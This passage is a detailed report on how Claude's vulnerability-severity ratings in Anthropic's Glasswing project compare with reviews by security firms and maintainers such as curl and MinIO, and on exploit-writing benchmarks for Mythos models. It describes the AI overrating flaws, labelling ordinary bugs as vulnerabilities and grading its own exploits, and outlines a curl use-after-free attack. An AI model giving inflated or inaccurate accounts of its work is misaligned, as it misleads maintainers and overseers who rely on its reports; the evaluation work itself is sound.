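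Garrity did not say how many findings had both ratings. The number was probably small, because most of Anthropic's findings were still secret, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that maintainers typically provide their ratings in published advisories. Flaws that maintainers fix and publish quickly may also differ from the rest.

Some of the gap would have appeared even if Claude had no tendency to exaggerate. Suppose 100 flaws deserve a High rating and 300 deserve Medium, and a rater puts 10% of each group in the other category. The rater is no more likely to overrate a flaw than to underrate one, but a quarter of the High ratings (30 of 120) are too high. Anthropic prioritizes severe findings when reporting to maintainers, so they see many of Claude's overestimates and few of its underestimates. The gap between 91.5% and 51.3% therefore overstates Claude's bias across all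 of its findings, although maintainers still receive the inflated ratings.

The same selection explains why 91.5% is so high. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) advises developers to distrust a scanner that marks nine out of ten findings as High or Critical. This is sensible for a scanner's full output, but Claude had given only 27% of its May findings those ratings.

Another reason the security firms tend to rate flaws lower than Claude does, according to Anthropic, is that they take each project's own severity rules into account. Claude rates a flaw before any maintainer has commented on it, and maintainers often have rules that Claude doesn't know. One project might treat any crash as serious, while another might consider crashes harmless because its program restarts automatically.

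Outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from missing context and how much from mistakes. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, June 2026) pointed out that the ledger gave the ratings without the CVSS metric values behind them, and that the raters may have used different methods. Anthropic defines severity on the dashboard as the assessor's "rating of impact". If Claude rated mainly the possible damage while maintainers used CVSS, which also considers what access the attacker needs, their ratings would differ even if they agreed on every fact.

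### Twenty-seven flaws with CVE records

Help Net Security published a smaller comparison that gives more detail about individual ratings. It covers the 27 advisories with CVE numbers, out of the 88 that Anthropic reported in May, and compares Claude's ratings with those from independent CVSS scoring and the maintainers.

| Rating | Claude | Independent scoring and maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
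| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Only one of Claude's eight Critical ratings held up. The combined number of High and Critical flaws fell only from 23 to 17, because many of the flaws that lost a Critical rating were still rated High. A headline that gives only the fall from eight to one makes the ratings look almost worthless, but combining the two levels hides most of the errors in the Critical ratings.

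Claude's rating differed from the later one for 14 of the 27 flaws. It was too high for 13 and too low for one, a flaw in jq, a command-line tool for processing JSON data. When jq joins very long strings, it can miscalculate how much memory it needs and write far past the end of what it allocated. The totals imply that the jq flaw's rating rose from Medium to High, since Claude rated nothing Low and the only flaw that ended up Critical was one it had already rated Critical.

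A ratio of 13 to one is much more lopsided than random errors would normally produce, even with some selection for severe findings. But 27 flaws are too few for a precise error rate, and they were among the first that maintainers fixed and published. Echo, which Help Net Security credits with compiling the figures, has a commercial interest in how companies prioritize flaws.

### How MinIO went from Critical to Medium

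MinIO is a program for storing large amounts of data, often across a cluster of servers. The servers prove their identity to each other with a token signed with the cluster's root password. Mythos Preview found that one kind of request between servers could read files outside the folders MinIO was supposed to use. According to a copy of Anthropic's record on Vulners, a vulnerability search service, Claude rated the flaw Critical, the security firm rated it High and the maintainer rated it Medium.

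The advisory in the public database GCVE explains the lower rating. The attacker must already have the root credential or control a server that has it. Anyone in that position can presumably already read everything stored in the cluster, so the flaw adds access only to other files on the servers. It doesn't let the attacker change files, and it doesn't affect single-server installations.

The CVSS 3.1 formula shows how much each of these facts matters. The vectors below are illustrative, because the ledger doesn't include the raters' answers.

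| Assumption about the attack | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can take complete control | 5.873 + 3.887 | 9.8 (Critical) |
| Anyone can read files but not change them | 3.595 + 3.887 | 7.5 (High) |
| Only someone with the root credential can read them | 3.595 + 1.235 | 4.9 (Medium) |

If the rater decides the other files are protected separately, Scope is Changed and the last two scores rise to 8.6 and 6.8, but their severity levels stay the same. Positive Technologies, a security company, lists the flaw at 6.9, also Medium. The limit to clusters shouldn't lower the base score, since FIRST tells raters to assume the vulnerable configuration.

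The root credential therefore accounts for only one of the two steps from Critical to Medium. A flaw that only lets an attacker read data can't score above 8.6 in version 3.1, so Claude must have assumed further damage or rated severity some other way. It may have assumed, for example, that an attacker would find passwords in the files and use them to take over the server. If so, it made the same mistake as the models in the study by Feng and colleagues, which rated possible consequences as if the report had shown them.

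Help Net Security argues that preconditions and deployment assumptions are hard to work out from source code. That is true of many flaws, but here the code itself checks for a token signed with the root password, so project-specific rules that Claude couldn't have known are a poor explanation for the missing precondition. The security firm's High rating also shows that experts can disagree about a flaw after investigating it.

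### November: why 88% agreement is less reassuring than it looks

The November 2 dashboard compares Claude's ratings with the security firms' ratings for 1,868 findings. The ratings matched exactly for 88.0% of findings and were within one level for 97.9%, almost the same as in April.

| Claude's rating | Firm: Critical | Firm: High | Firm: Medium | Firm: Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
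| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude and the firms agreed often, partly because the firms rated 65% of these flaws High, so rating every flaw High without reading the reports would have matched them that often. Claude's Critical ratings were much less reliable than its High ones. The firms agreed with only 170 of the 302 Critical ratings, or 56%, and reduced most of the others to High. Where Claude and the firms disagreed, Claude's rating was higher in 169 cases and lower in 56.

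Claude rated 1,430 flaws High or Critical, and the firms rated 1,411 that way. Of Claude's 1,430, 1,373 (96%) were still High or Critical after review. In May, the comparable figure for real flaws was 68.9%.

An improvement in Claude's ratings can't explain that difference, because the November table is supposed to include older findings. By May, reviewers had lowered 493 real flaws from High or Critical to Medium or Low. The November table contains only 57 such cases, so at least 436 earlier ones are missing.

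The likely reason is that the table covers only findings in the ledger, meaning those that Anthropic has reported to maintainers or plans to report. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, more than three times the number in the table. Anthropic reports severe findings first, so a flaw that a firm has just reduced from High to Medium may stay in the queue for months, and the disagreement about its severity doesn't appear in the table until it leaves the queue. The 198 reports from April may have gone through a similar selection, which would explain why agreement was so high then too.

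The 88% is accurate for the findings in the table, but it doesn't measure how often Claude is right about a new finding. The May figures are a better guide because they include the flaws that reviewers downgraded or rejected. They would be more useful if Anthropic updated them to include the thousands of findings the firms have reviewed since.

The projection of nearly 3,900 left out flaws that Claude had underrated. In the table, the firms raised 38 of the 438 Medium and Low ratings to High or Critical. That share is probably inflated, because Anthropic is more likely to report a flaw whose rating has been raised. But Claude had rated more than 16,800 findings Medium or Low by May, and if only 2% of those were severe, the total would rise by over 300.

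### Ratings that nobody reviews first

In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends Claude's findings and severity ratings to open-source maintainers who sign up, without human review. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that professional testers examined 97 High and Critical findings from an early version. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid.

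The share of false alarms was therefore about 1%, compared with 9.4% in May. That is encouraging, but it only measures whether the flaws were real. A real flaw can meet the criteria for disclosure and still be less severe than Claude's rating. Anthropic acknowledges that the scanner's reports can overstate severity or get a project's security assumptions wrong, and according to Cornelißen it also concedes that some maintainers consider the ratings inflated. Maintainers can now instruct the scanner on how to rate severity and which inputs to treat as hostile. This should help with project-specific rules, but probably less with a missed precondition like the one in MinIO.

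The data-transfer program curl has had worse results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 34 published reports from Anthropic. Curl's developers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as Low, with the other nine awaiting assessment. Cornelißen traces these numbers to a LinkedIn post by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. In May, Stenberg had also described spending hours on five supposedly confirmed Mythos findings, only one of which was a vulnerability, rated Low. Experts have examined curl's code for many years, so severe flaws may be rarer there than in most programs. But rejecting a report takes a maintainer the same work however well the scanner does elsewhere.

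Inflated ratings will soon also give some maintainers less time to respond. Unreviewed scanner reports carry no mandatory deadline, but a disclosure period can start once Anthropic has validated a finding. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces shorter periods, under which a maintainer will have 30 days instead of 45 to deal with a Medium flaw if it keeps an inflated rating.

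### The dispute over the "thousands"

VulnCheck has been the most persistent critic of the April claim. Garrity wrote in November that the claim came with so little evidence that he wondered whether Glasswing was "more of an overhyped marketing campaign". By then he had found 442 CVE records he could attribute to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026, and knew of two that attackers had exploited. He called it "a staggering failure" that Anthropic's ledger marked only 217 findings as fixed.

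Some of these figures don't measure severity. The number of fixes depends on how quickly Anthropic reports flaws and how much time maintainers have. Garrity also chose the lower of two available counts. Cornelißen compared Garrity's figures with the dashboard and found that Anthropic listed 629 flaws as patched, of which 217 had the status "fixed" in the ledger. The low number of exploited flaws is weak evidence of low severity because most of the flaws were secret until recently. Garrity's strongest evidence on severity is his comparison with the maintainers' ratings, which Anthropic's own May review broadly supports. He considers AI a valuable tool for finding vulnerabilities but objects to what Anthropic claimed for this project.

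Anthropic's main reply is that disclosure rules limit what it can show. Publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, and Anthropic argued in May that public vulnerabilities are therefore a lagging indicator of what its models can do. In April, Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published hash commitments so that outsiders could later confirm that Anthropic had the flaws and exploits when it said it did.

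This is a good reason to withhold the details of unpatched flaws, but not everything critics have asked for. Once a flaw is public, publishing the CVSS answers behind Claude's rating gives an attacker little information beyond what is already in the advisory. Explaining how Anthropic chose the 1,752 findings for review wouldn't endanger anyone either.

The evidence from outside Anthropic is indirect. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026), written for Epoch AI, documents a surge in High and Critical CVE records. This surge makes it more plausible that Glasswing found many severe vulnerabilities, but most of the records can't be traced to the project.

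The April claim that Anthropic's models have found thousands of High and Critical flaws is probably true by now. Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 in open-source software by May, and the firms reviewed about 4,500 more findings between then and November. If only a quarter of those were High or Critical, the total would pass 2,000. Duplicates could lower it, since VulnCheck counted more than 1,600 marked in Anthropic's records. But the claim also covered commercial software, which the dashboard leaves out.

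The April projection of more than a thousand additional Critical flaws has much weaker support. In November the firms rated only 189 of the 1,868 findings in the table Critical, although Anthropic gives priority to such flaws when it reports them. Reviewers still haven't checked thousands of candidates, and commercial software may contain many Critical flaws that outsiders can't count. But when people have checked Claude's Critical ratings, they have often found them too high.

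## How outside firms, maintainers and sealed records check a lab's findings

The security firms and maintainers who correct Claude's ratings also check whether its findings are real. Anthropic publishes a sealed record of each finding it reports or plans to report, so outsiders can later confirm that nobody rewrote it.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic's dashboard follows findings from the model's first suspicion to a released fix. These were the totals on November 2, 2026:

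| Stage | Findings | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Claude |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | Anthropic, which passes findings to them |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | The firms |
| Reported to maintainers after a firm's review | 1,862 | Anthropic and the firms |
| Reported to maintainers without one | 3,225 | Anthropic |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 3,635 | Maintainers |
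| Patched | 629 | Maintainers |

Six security firms share the review work. According to Anthropic, a firm reproduces the problem, decides whether it is a real bug and how severe it is, and then writes a report for the maintainer.

The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but maintainers had received only 1,862 of them. Anthropic attributes the backlog to limited capacity. Some of the other 4,147 will probably never be sent to maintainers, because the confirmed total includes bugs that someone else had already reported.

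Of the 5,087 findings that maintainers had received, 3,225 (63%) came directly from Anthropic rather than through an outside firm. Anthropic warns that these may include false positives, and some maintainers ask for unreviewed findings. Anthropic's disclosure policy, however, states that every report "generally" reflects a finding that a human security researcher has reviewed and confirmed. The warning and the policy can both be true if Anthropic's own staff checked the direct reports, but the dashboard doesn't show how many they checked. Until the maintainers respond, outsiders have only Anthropic's word that these findings are real.

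### What the 94.2% counts

The 6,009 confirmed findings are 94.2% of those the firms reviewed, which Anthropic calls its true positive rate. Anthropic also counts duplicates of known bugs as successes, along with bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because they fall outside the project's threat model or affect code that attackers can't normally reach. It does this because the firms decide first, and it learns only later what the maintainers think. Anthropic concedes that firms can make mistakes, and considers the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure of impact.

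The rate therefore shows how often a reviewer confirmed that a bug Claude reported was real. It counts a crash in unreachable code the same as a bug that lets an attacker take complete control, so it doesn't show how many of the confirmed bugs endanger anyone.

VulnCheck found it odd that the rate rose from 91.4% in September to 94.2% in November, even though Anthropic had marked far more findings as duplicates or withdrawn than as fixed. It suspects that the rate is never updated to reflect what is later learned about a finding. Duplicates don't lower the rate by definition, because Anthropic still counts finding a known bug as a success. Anthropic withdraws a record when it retracts a finding, but also when someone edits the details and the finding gets a new record, so the number of withdrawals is a poor estimate of the number of false alarms.

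The reviewing firms also work for Anthropic, whose findings they review, so a firm that wants more work has some reason to avoid disappointing it. The firms rejected 367 findings and lowered Claude's severity ratings three times as often as they raised them, which is evidence that they don't simply approve what they receive. A harder test would count the firm-confirmed findings that maintainers later rejected, but the dashboard's headline totals don't include that figure. The 94.2% also can't be applied to the direct reports, or to the more than 25,000 candidates still waiting for review, because Anthropic gives the firms the most severe findings first.

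### What a sealed record proves

Anthropic seals its findings with a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the document. Anthropic writes up each finding in a fixed format, runs the text through SHA-3-512, and publishes the result in a ledger as a hash commitment. The ledger had 7,349 entries in November.

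The sealed document names the project and the exact version of the code, and describes the flaw and how to reproduce it. It also contains a hash of the exploit or test file and the severity ratings that Claude and the security firm had given by then. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the document, and anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one in the ledger.

Suppose a lab had sealed its Paperboat report with a rating of High, and the maintainer later settled on Medium. If the lab then changed its rating to Medium to look more accurate, the report would no longer match its hash. When a security firm revises a rating, Anthropic shows the new one beside the sealed one, so researchers can measure how well the original ratings held up, at least for findings whose details are public.

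A matching hash proves that Anthropic had the document by the time the hash became public, but not that the date printed next to the entry is correct. Anthropic takes that date from its own records, and says it can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. The printed date can also be long before the hash became public, because Anthropic updates the ledger in batches. Garrity counted only two such updates between May and early September. If a finding dated June first appeared in the late August batch, outsiders can confirm only that Anthropic had the document by late August.

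A matching hash also doesn't prove that the document is true. Somebody could have sealed the invented SQLite advisories, including the 9.8 ratings, and every hash would have matched. Outsiders can test a severity rating only when they can read the report and try the attack.

If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the ledger keeps the hash and the date but never identifies the software or the flaw. VulnCheck counted 419 withdrawn entries in November, and outsiders can't tell how many concealed an embarrassing mistake and how many were routine edits. Most candidates have no ledger entry, so the total of 37,966 rests on Anthropic's own count.

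### Totals that did not match

In September, Garrity compared the dashboard with the ledger and found several contradictions. The dashboard reported 421 patched findings, but the ledger listed only 202 as "fixed". Anthropic's separate list of CVE records had 70 entries, while the main ledger had 82. For GitHub advisories, the figures were 49 and 77. He wondered whether AI had helped to compile the ledger and too few people had checked it.

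Anthropic has since published several corrections. Some are minor, such as a time zone change that moved certain dates by a day. The most important, in the November update, lowered three totals, including the number of findings reported to maintainers. Anthropic had discovered that many reported findings were duplicates of each other, and it stopped counting them.

According to VulnCheck, the number of entries Anthropic marked as duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November (it also gives the figure as 1,654). Anthropic uses that label only when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug, so the rise shows that it had been counting some of its discoveries more than once. VulnCheck blames slow reporting, which gives other people time to find the same flaws first, but Anthropic withdraws an entry if somebody else had already reported the flaw. If all 1,670 duplicates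 had been in the reported total, they would have made up about a quarter of it. Double counting inflates a lab's total even when every individual severity rating is correct.

The November figures for reported findings are more consistent. Subtracting the duplicates and withdrawals from the 7,349 ledger entries leaves about 5,260, close to the 5,087 that Anthropic says it has reported. The difference could be findings that Anthropic has sealed but not yet sent. Garrity counted 191 of these in September.

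The gap between the dashboard's 629 patched findings and the ledger's 217 fixed ones remains, and delay alone can't explain it. If the ledger were two months behind, it would have shown about 421. Anthropic doesn't mention the discrepancy in its published corrections.

### How curl judged the findings

The curl project publishes every vulnerability report after handling it, so outsiders can see each of the maintainers' verdicts. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) explains what was wrong with four of the five findings from May, which only the model had "confirmed". Three described limitations already mentioned in curl's documentation, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

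A larger test followed in November, after curl had signed up for Anthropic's OSS Scanner. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the scanner sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one e-mail and rated one Medium and 44 Low. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all Low. They classified 36 as "just a bug" and three as not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. These verdicts replace VulnCheck's earlier count, which covered only 34 of the reports.

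Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described something that needed fixing, but only five (11%) described a vulnerability. A reviewer who counted every real bug as a true positive would have given the scanner a score close to Anthropic's 94.2%. The scanner's error was to call ordinary bugs vulnerabilities. It rated almost all of the flaws Low, so it did not exaggerate their severity by much, but this kind of error adds to a lab's total without inflating any High or Critical ratings.

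The curl results also weaken Anthropic's case for counting patches. Within two weeks the maintainers had dealt with about 30 of the 41 problems, and at least 25 of those were not vulnerabilities. A patch shows that the maintainer found something worth fixing, but it may not have been a security problem.

About 43% of the other vulnerability reports that curl received in 2026 turned out to be just bugs, compared with 80% of the scanner's. Practically all recent reports involved AI, so its use can't explain the difference. One likely cause is that a person usually decides which findings to submit, while the scanner sends everything it considers a vulnerability. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the scanner, because curl had recently tightened its criteria for rating a flaw Low. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15–16%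 in the spring, so the scanner's 11% is not drastically lower.

Stenberg (2026) describes AI as great at finding bugs but "weak at understanding security context" in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for an October talk. He explains elsewhere that many reports combine curl's options in ways that no real program would. Others describe a failure that happens every time, so any developer who wrote a program that triggered it would notice at once. Curl does misbehave in these cases, but no attacker is likely to benefit.

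### Why curl does not use CVSS

The curl project rates vulnerabilities as Low, Medium, High or Critical. It refuses to give them CVSS scores because, in its view, CVSS often fails to reflect all the relevant factors. Its maintainers consider much the same factors as CVSS, such as where the attacker must be and what damage is possible, but also how curl was built, which protocols the attack needs and how many people use them. They often compare a new flaw with ones they have rated recently. A flaw is Low if it is truly hard or unlikely to exploit, for instance because it needs precise timing or rarely used options.

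This conflicts with the CVSS rule that raters must assume the vulnerable configuration. Suppose a flaw gives an attacker complete control, but only with exact timing and an option that hardly anyone uses. CVSS version 3.1 would score it 8.1, with Attack Complexity rated High because of the timing and no reduction for the rare option. The maintainers of curl might well call it Low. Neither rating is wrong, because the CVSS score is more useful to the few people who use the option, while curl's label better describes the danger to everyone else.

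A label without a CVSS vector is harder to challenge. The curl project partly makes up for this by discussing minor flaws in public. Since October 26, reporters have had to submit anything below High on GitHub, where everyone can read it (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Maintainers tag each report with their verdict. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg (2026) promises to reconsider a rating if someone makes a convincing case against it.

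### The High flaw that Anthropic found

The scanner has also found one of curl's worst flaws in years. Luna Tong, a researcher at Anthropic, reported it on September 15, before curl had joined the program. Curl's security team confirmed it within hours and moved the next release forward by two weeks. *A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that the flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after freeing it.

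The attack requires a program that uses curl to upload a file to a malicious server. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply and then cancels the transfer. The program discards its record of the transfer, but curl keeps the record's old memory address. While closing the connection, curl can download data from the server to that address, treat it as the old record, and run code the attacker chose.

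Stenberg lists six conditions for a successful attack. For example, the upload has to be about 135 kilobytes, and the attacker has only about 23 bytes for the malicious data. Curl must also reserve memory in a particular order, which varies between Linux versions and between the programs that use curl. An attempt would most likely cause a crash. For these reasons, the maintainers rated the flaw High rather than Critical.

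CVSS would have given this flaw the same severity level. A network attack that has High complexity, needs no account and gives complete control scores 8.1, or 7.5 if the rater counts the victim's upload as User Interaction. But CVSS rates the complexity of every difficult attack as High, so a flaw with one difficult condition would get the same score as this one, which has six.

Stenberg (2026) notes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that before this flaw, curl had published only two High vulnerabilities since 2021. Finding this one probably helped curl's users more than the 45 findings in November did. The maintainers also reacted quickly to this serious report, which is a reason to trust their many rejections.

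### Empty reports and large counts

On August 24, three weeks before Tong's report, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security, OpenAI's code-scanning agent, showed an empty list. The security company AISLE then ran its own system. Fort (2026) writes in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that the system produced 29 reports within a day and that six flaws received CVE records.

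AISLE sells a competing product, but curl's maintainers have confirmed that it has found more of their vulnerabilities than anyone else. The High-severity flaw followed on September 15. An empty report therefore shows only that one tool, used in one way, found nothing that day. A lab that cited it as evidence that the code was safe would be minimizing, even if it reported the result accurately.

Maintainers can also run these models themselves. By May, curl's developers had used AI tools, including Codex Security and AISLE's, to help make 200 to 300 fixes, about a dozen or more of which were for vulnerabilities. Mozilla reported that Mythos had found 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser, according to Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood*. This count comes from the people who know the code and have to fix it, so it is better evidence of real flaws than a lab's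 list of candidates, but it doesn't show how many of the flaws were severe.

### When maintainers understate or ignore flaws

Relying on maintainers also has risks. When curl raises its requirements for a Low rating, a flaw that would have received a CVE record last year may now count as just a bug. Stenberg has said he wants to turn down more reports because flaws that hurt no real users create work for everyone. He is probably right about many of them, but an overworked maintainer has an incentive to judge flaws harmless.

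The CVE Program limits a maintainer's ability to dismiss findings. The curl project is its own CVE Numbering Authority, so it decides whether its flaws get CVE records, but reporters can appeal. Its maintainers considered dismissing all Low flaws but decided against it because another organization would then issue the records. Companies that distribute open-source software may also rate a flaw differently from its maintainer. Red Hat's *Navigating Mythos and Project Glasswing Findings* explains that the company rates flaws on its own four-point scale and considers how it builds, packages and deploys the software.

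Maintainers can't rate the severity of a flaw if they won't read the report. Some maintainers of GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux, prohibit AI-generated text in bug reports. In *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*, Catanzaro (2026) argues that they might as well ban vulnerability reports, since AI now writes the overwhelming majority of them. He concedes that such reports are too long, often exaggerate severity and sometimes contain invented evidence. The usual compromise is to make people rewrite them, but he thinks few would do that for a hundred findings and the rest would give up or publish the flaws elsewhere.

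The curl project accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, to give its exhausted maintainers a rest. The CVE Program had warned that CNAs must respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours. Stenberg replied that somebody else could assign a CVE number in an emergency (*All posts by Daniel Stenberg*). No emergency came up, and he considers the break a success, though he says nobody knows yet whether attackers gained anything from it.

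### What Anthropic does when a maintainer disagrees

Anthropic generally defers to maintainers on severity, so under the 2027 timelines a maintainer who lowers a flaw from High to Medium will have 45 days instead of 30. The main exception is a flaw that attackers are already using. The target is then seven days, and Anthropic may add seven more if the maintainer is working on a fix. The policy allows for other exceptions but doesn't name any.

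If Anthropic has built a reliable exploit and the maintainer rates the flaw Low, the maintainer's rating would normally stand until somebody detects an attack. Relying on detection is a weak safeguard for a secret flaw, because few people know what to look for.

If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and it still publishes when the deadline passes. If these rules had applied during curl's break, a High flaw reported on July 1 would have gone to a coordinator on July 16 and become due for publication on July 31, before the maintainers returned. Anthropic can extend deadlines in unusual circumstances, but its policy doesn't specify whether a holiday would count.

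Although the maintainer's rating takes precedence, the ledger also lists any ratings by Claude and the security firm, so readers can see where experts disagreed.

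## Exploit tests and capability levels: scoring a model too high or too low

A lab that infers danger from a model's test score is assuming that the model would do about as well against real targets, that malicious people can use it, and that they couldn't do the same damage without it. Whether the first assumption holds depends on the test conditions, which people often leave out when they repeat the score.

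### 181 exploits for Firefox

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a test built from crashes that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, found in version 147 of the Firefox browser. Mozilla fixed the underlying flaws in version 148. The model being tested receives the crashes, sorted into 50 categories, and a copy of the engine that runs JavaScript, the code in web pages. It has to write an exploit that reads a secret and copies it to another folder, which JavaScript alone can't do. Each category is the suggested starting point for five trials, 250 in all, but the model can look through the other crashes and pick a more promising one. A full exploit scores 1 and partial control scores 0.5.

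Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit in 181 trials (72.4%) and gained partial control in 29 more. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

Help Net Security lists three conditions that should be reported with the 181. Every trial starts from a crash that someone had already found, the test leaves out the browser's sandbox and other protections, and Anthropic designed and ran it without independent replication. The missing sandbox matters most for judging danger. Firefox runs each page's code in a process with little access to the rest of the computer, so a success in the test is only one step of an attack on a user. An attacker who takes over the JavaScript engine still has to break out of that process. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview once combined four flaws in a browser to get through all of its sandboxes, so the model may be able to complete the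 remaining step, but the 181 doesn't measure how often it would succeed.

Anthropic found that almost all the successful trials relied on the same two bugs, whichever category they had started from, so the number also doesn't mean that the model can exploit 72% of Firefox's flaws. When Anthropic repeated the test without those two bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Altogether it could exploit four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, and not reliably. The comparison of 181 exploits against two is also accurate, but it sounds far more dramatic. The larger numbers are still useful, because an attacker needs only one good exploit, and they show that Mythos Preview could usually pick out the best bug and exploit it.

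Newer models have nearly reached the maximum score, so the test can hardly measure further improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5 wrote 221 working exploits and Mythos 5.1 wrote 245. Some of the recent gain may come from memory, because Mythos 5.1's training data run to June 2026, months after Anthropic first wrote about these flaws. Carlini and colleagues noticed a similar problem when Mythos Preview attacked some known Linux flaws and referred to other people's published exploitation guides.

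### A five-tier scale for crashes

In another of Anthropic's tests, the model has no crash to start from. The test uses software from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that constantly feeds unusual data to open-source programs to see whether they crash. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data, and graded the worst crash the model could cause. The grades range from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, a complete control-flow hijack, in which the attacker decides which instructions the program runs next.

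Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused between 150 and 175 crashes at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2, and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at tiers 1 and 2 combined and a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and it reached tier 5, where the model takes control, on ten fully patched targets. It would be misleading to report ten successes across 7,000 entry points as a 99.9% failure rate, because each entry point got only one attempt and the older models never got past tier 3.

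The tiers measure only how much control the attacker gains over a program's memory. CVSS also counts preconditions and damage, so the two can rank flaws very differently. Suppose a model reaches tier 5 in a program that converts old image files on a person's own computer. The victim has to open a malicious file, so Attack Vector is Local and User Interaction is Required. The attack works at will, needs no account and gives complete control of the program but nothing beyond it, so the score is 7.8. A tier 1 crash in a server that anyone can reach over the internet, with no effect except that the service stops, scores 7.5. Although the two flaws are at opposite ends of Anthropic's scale, their CVSS scores differ by only 0.3 points. A lab with ten tier 5 findings therefore can't tell from the tier alone whether it has ten Critical vulnerabilities.

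Anthropic has since changed the test. The version in the Mythos 5.1 system card uses about 830 entry points where a crashing input was already known, which the model isn't shown. The five grades now run from 0.2 for a memory-safety crash to 1.0 for a control-flow hijack, and Anthropic considers anything above 0.4 a more serious risk. Mythos 5.1 got the top grade on 17 targets, Mythos 5 on 13 and the general-purpose model Opus 5 on four. Each model caused some kind of crash in about 79% of trials.

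Mythos Preview had caused crashes at fewer than 9% of its 7,000 entry points. The jump from 9% to 79% is almost no evidence of progress, because Anthropic had removed the entry points with no known crash. The difference between 17 and 13 is small enough to be luck. Only the gap between the Mythos models and Opus 5 at the top grade is fairly convincing, and it fits the Firefox test, where Opus 5 wrote 131 exploits.

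### Two academic benchmarks

ExploitBench and ExploitGym are benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, that university researchers built with help from industry. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, describe how Mythos Preview did on both. Their conditions differ from those of the Firefox test and from each other:

| Test | What the model starts with | Defenses | Who ran the Claude trials | Mythos Preview's result |
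|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Known crashes | Browser sandbox removed | Anthropic | Exploit in 181 of 250 trials |
| ExploitBench | A vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it | On | Anthropic, with results checked by the benchmark's creators | Full exploit for 21 of 41 flaws |
| ExploitGym | Source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it | Off | Anthropic | Exploit for 157 of 898 flaws |

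ExploitBench uses flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome. It breaks an attack into 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes, and software checks each one automatically. The checks repeat the exploit with the memory arranged differently, to catch models that have only noted down a memory address. No other model wrote a full exploit with the standard tools, although one wrote two with its developer's own tools. The result is better evidence than the Firefox figure because the defenses were on and the benchmark's creators, at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, reviewed Anthropic's results and transcripts. Even so, the top level means taking over one browser tab, and the attacker would still need to get from there to the rest of the computer.

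Mythos 5.1 probably improved on Mythos Preview by much more than the three-point difference between their reported exploit rates. In September, Mythos 5.1 produced full exploits in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. Mythos Preview's 51% is the share of flaws it exploited at least once in six runs (21 of 41). Its success rate per run would also be 51% only if it had succeeded in all six runs for each of those 21 flaws.

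ExploitGym covers more kinds of software, including the Linux kernel. The model has two hours to break in and retrieve a secret string, and a second model judges whether it used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, a rate of 17%, which could understate or overstate the danger. It retrieved the secret on 226 tasks, but 69 didn't count because it used a different flaw, a distinction that wouldn't matter to an attacker. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, also reports that ExploitGym's creators said only 60–70% of the flaws allow an attacker to run code, so the model solved about 27% of the solvable tasks. The rate could overstate the danger because the 157 successes came from runs with standard defenses switched off, and some of those exploits would fail on a normally configured system.

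By September the benchmark had 869 tasks. In Anthropic's runs, the model being tested also served as the judge, so it might have graded its own exploits too leniently. That could inflate the count of intended exploits but not the number of break-ins, because the model can't fake the secret string.

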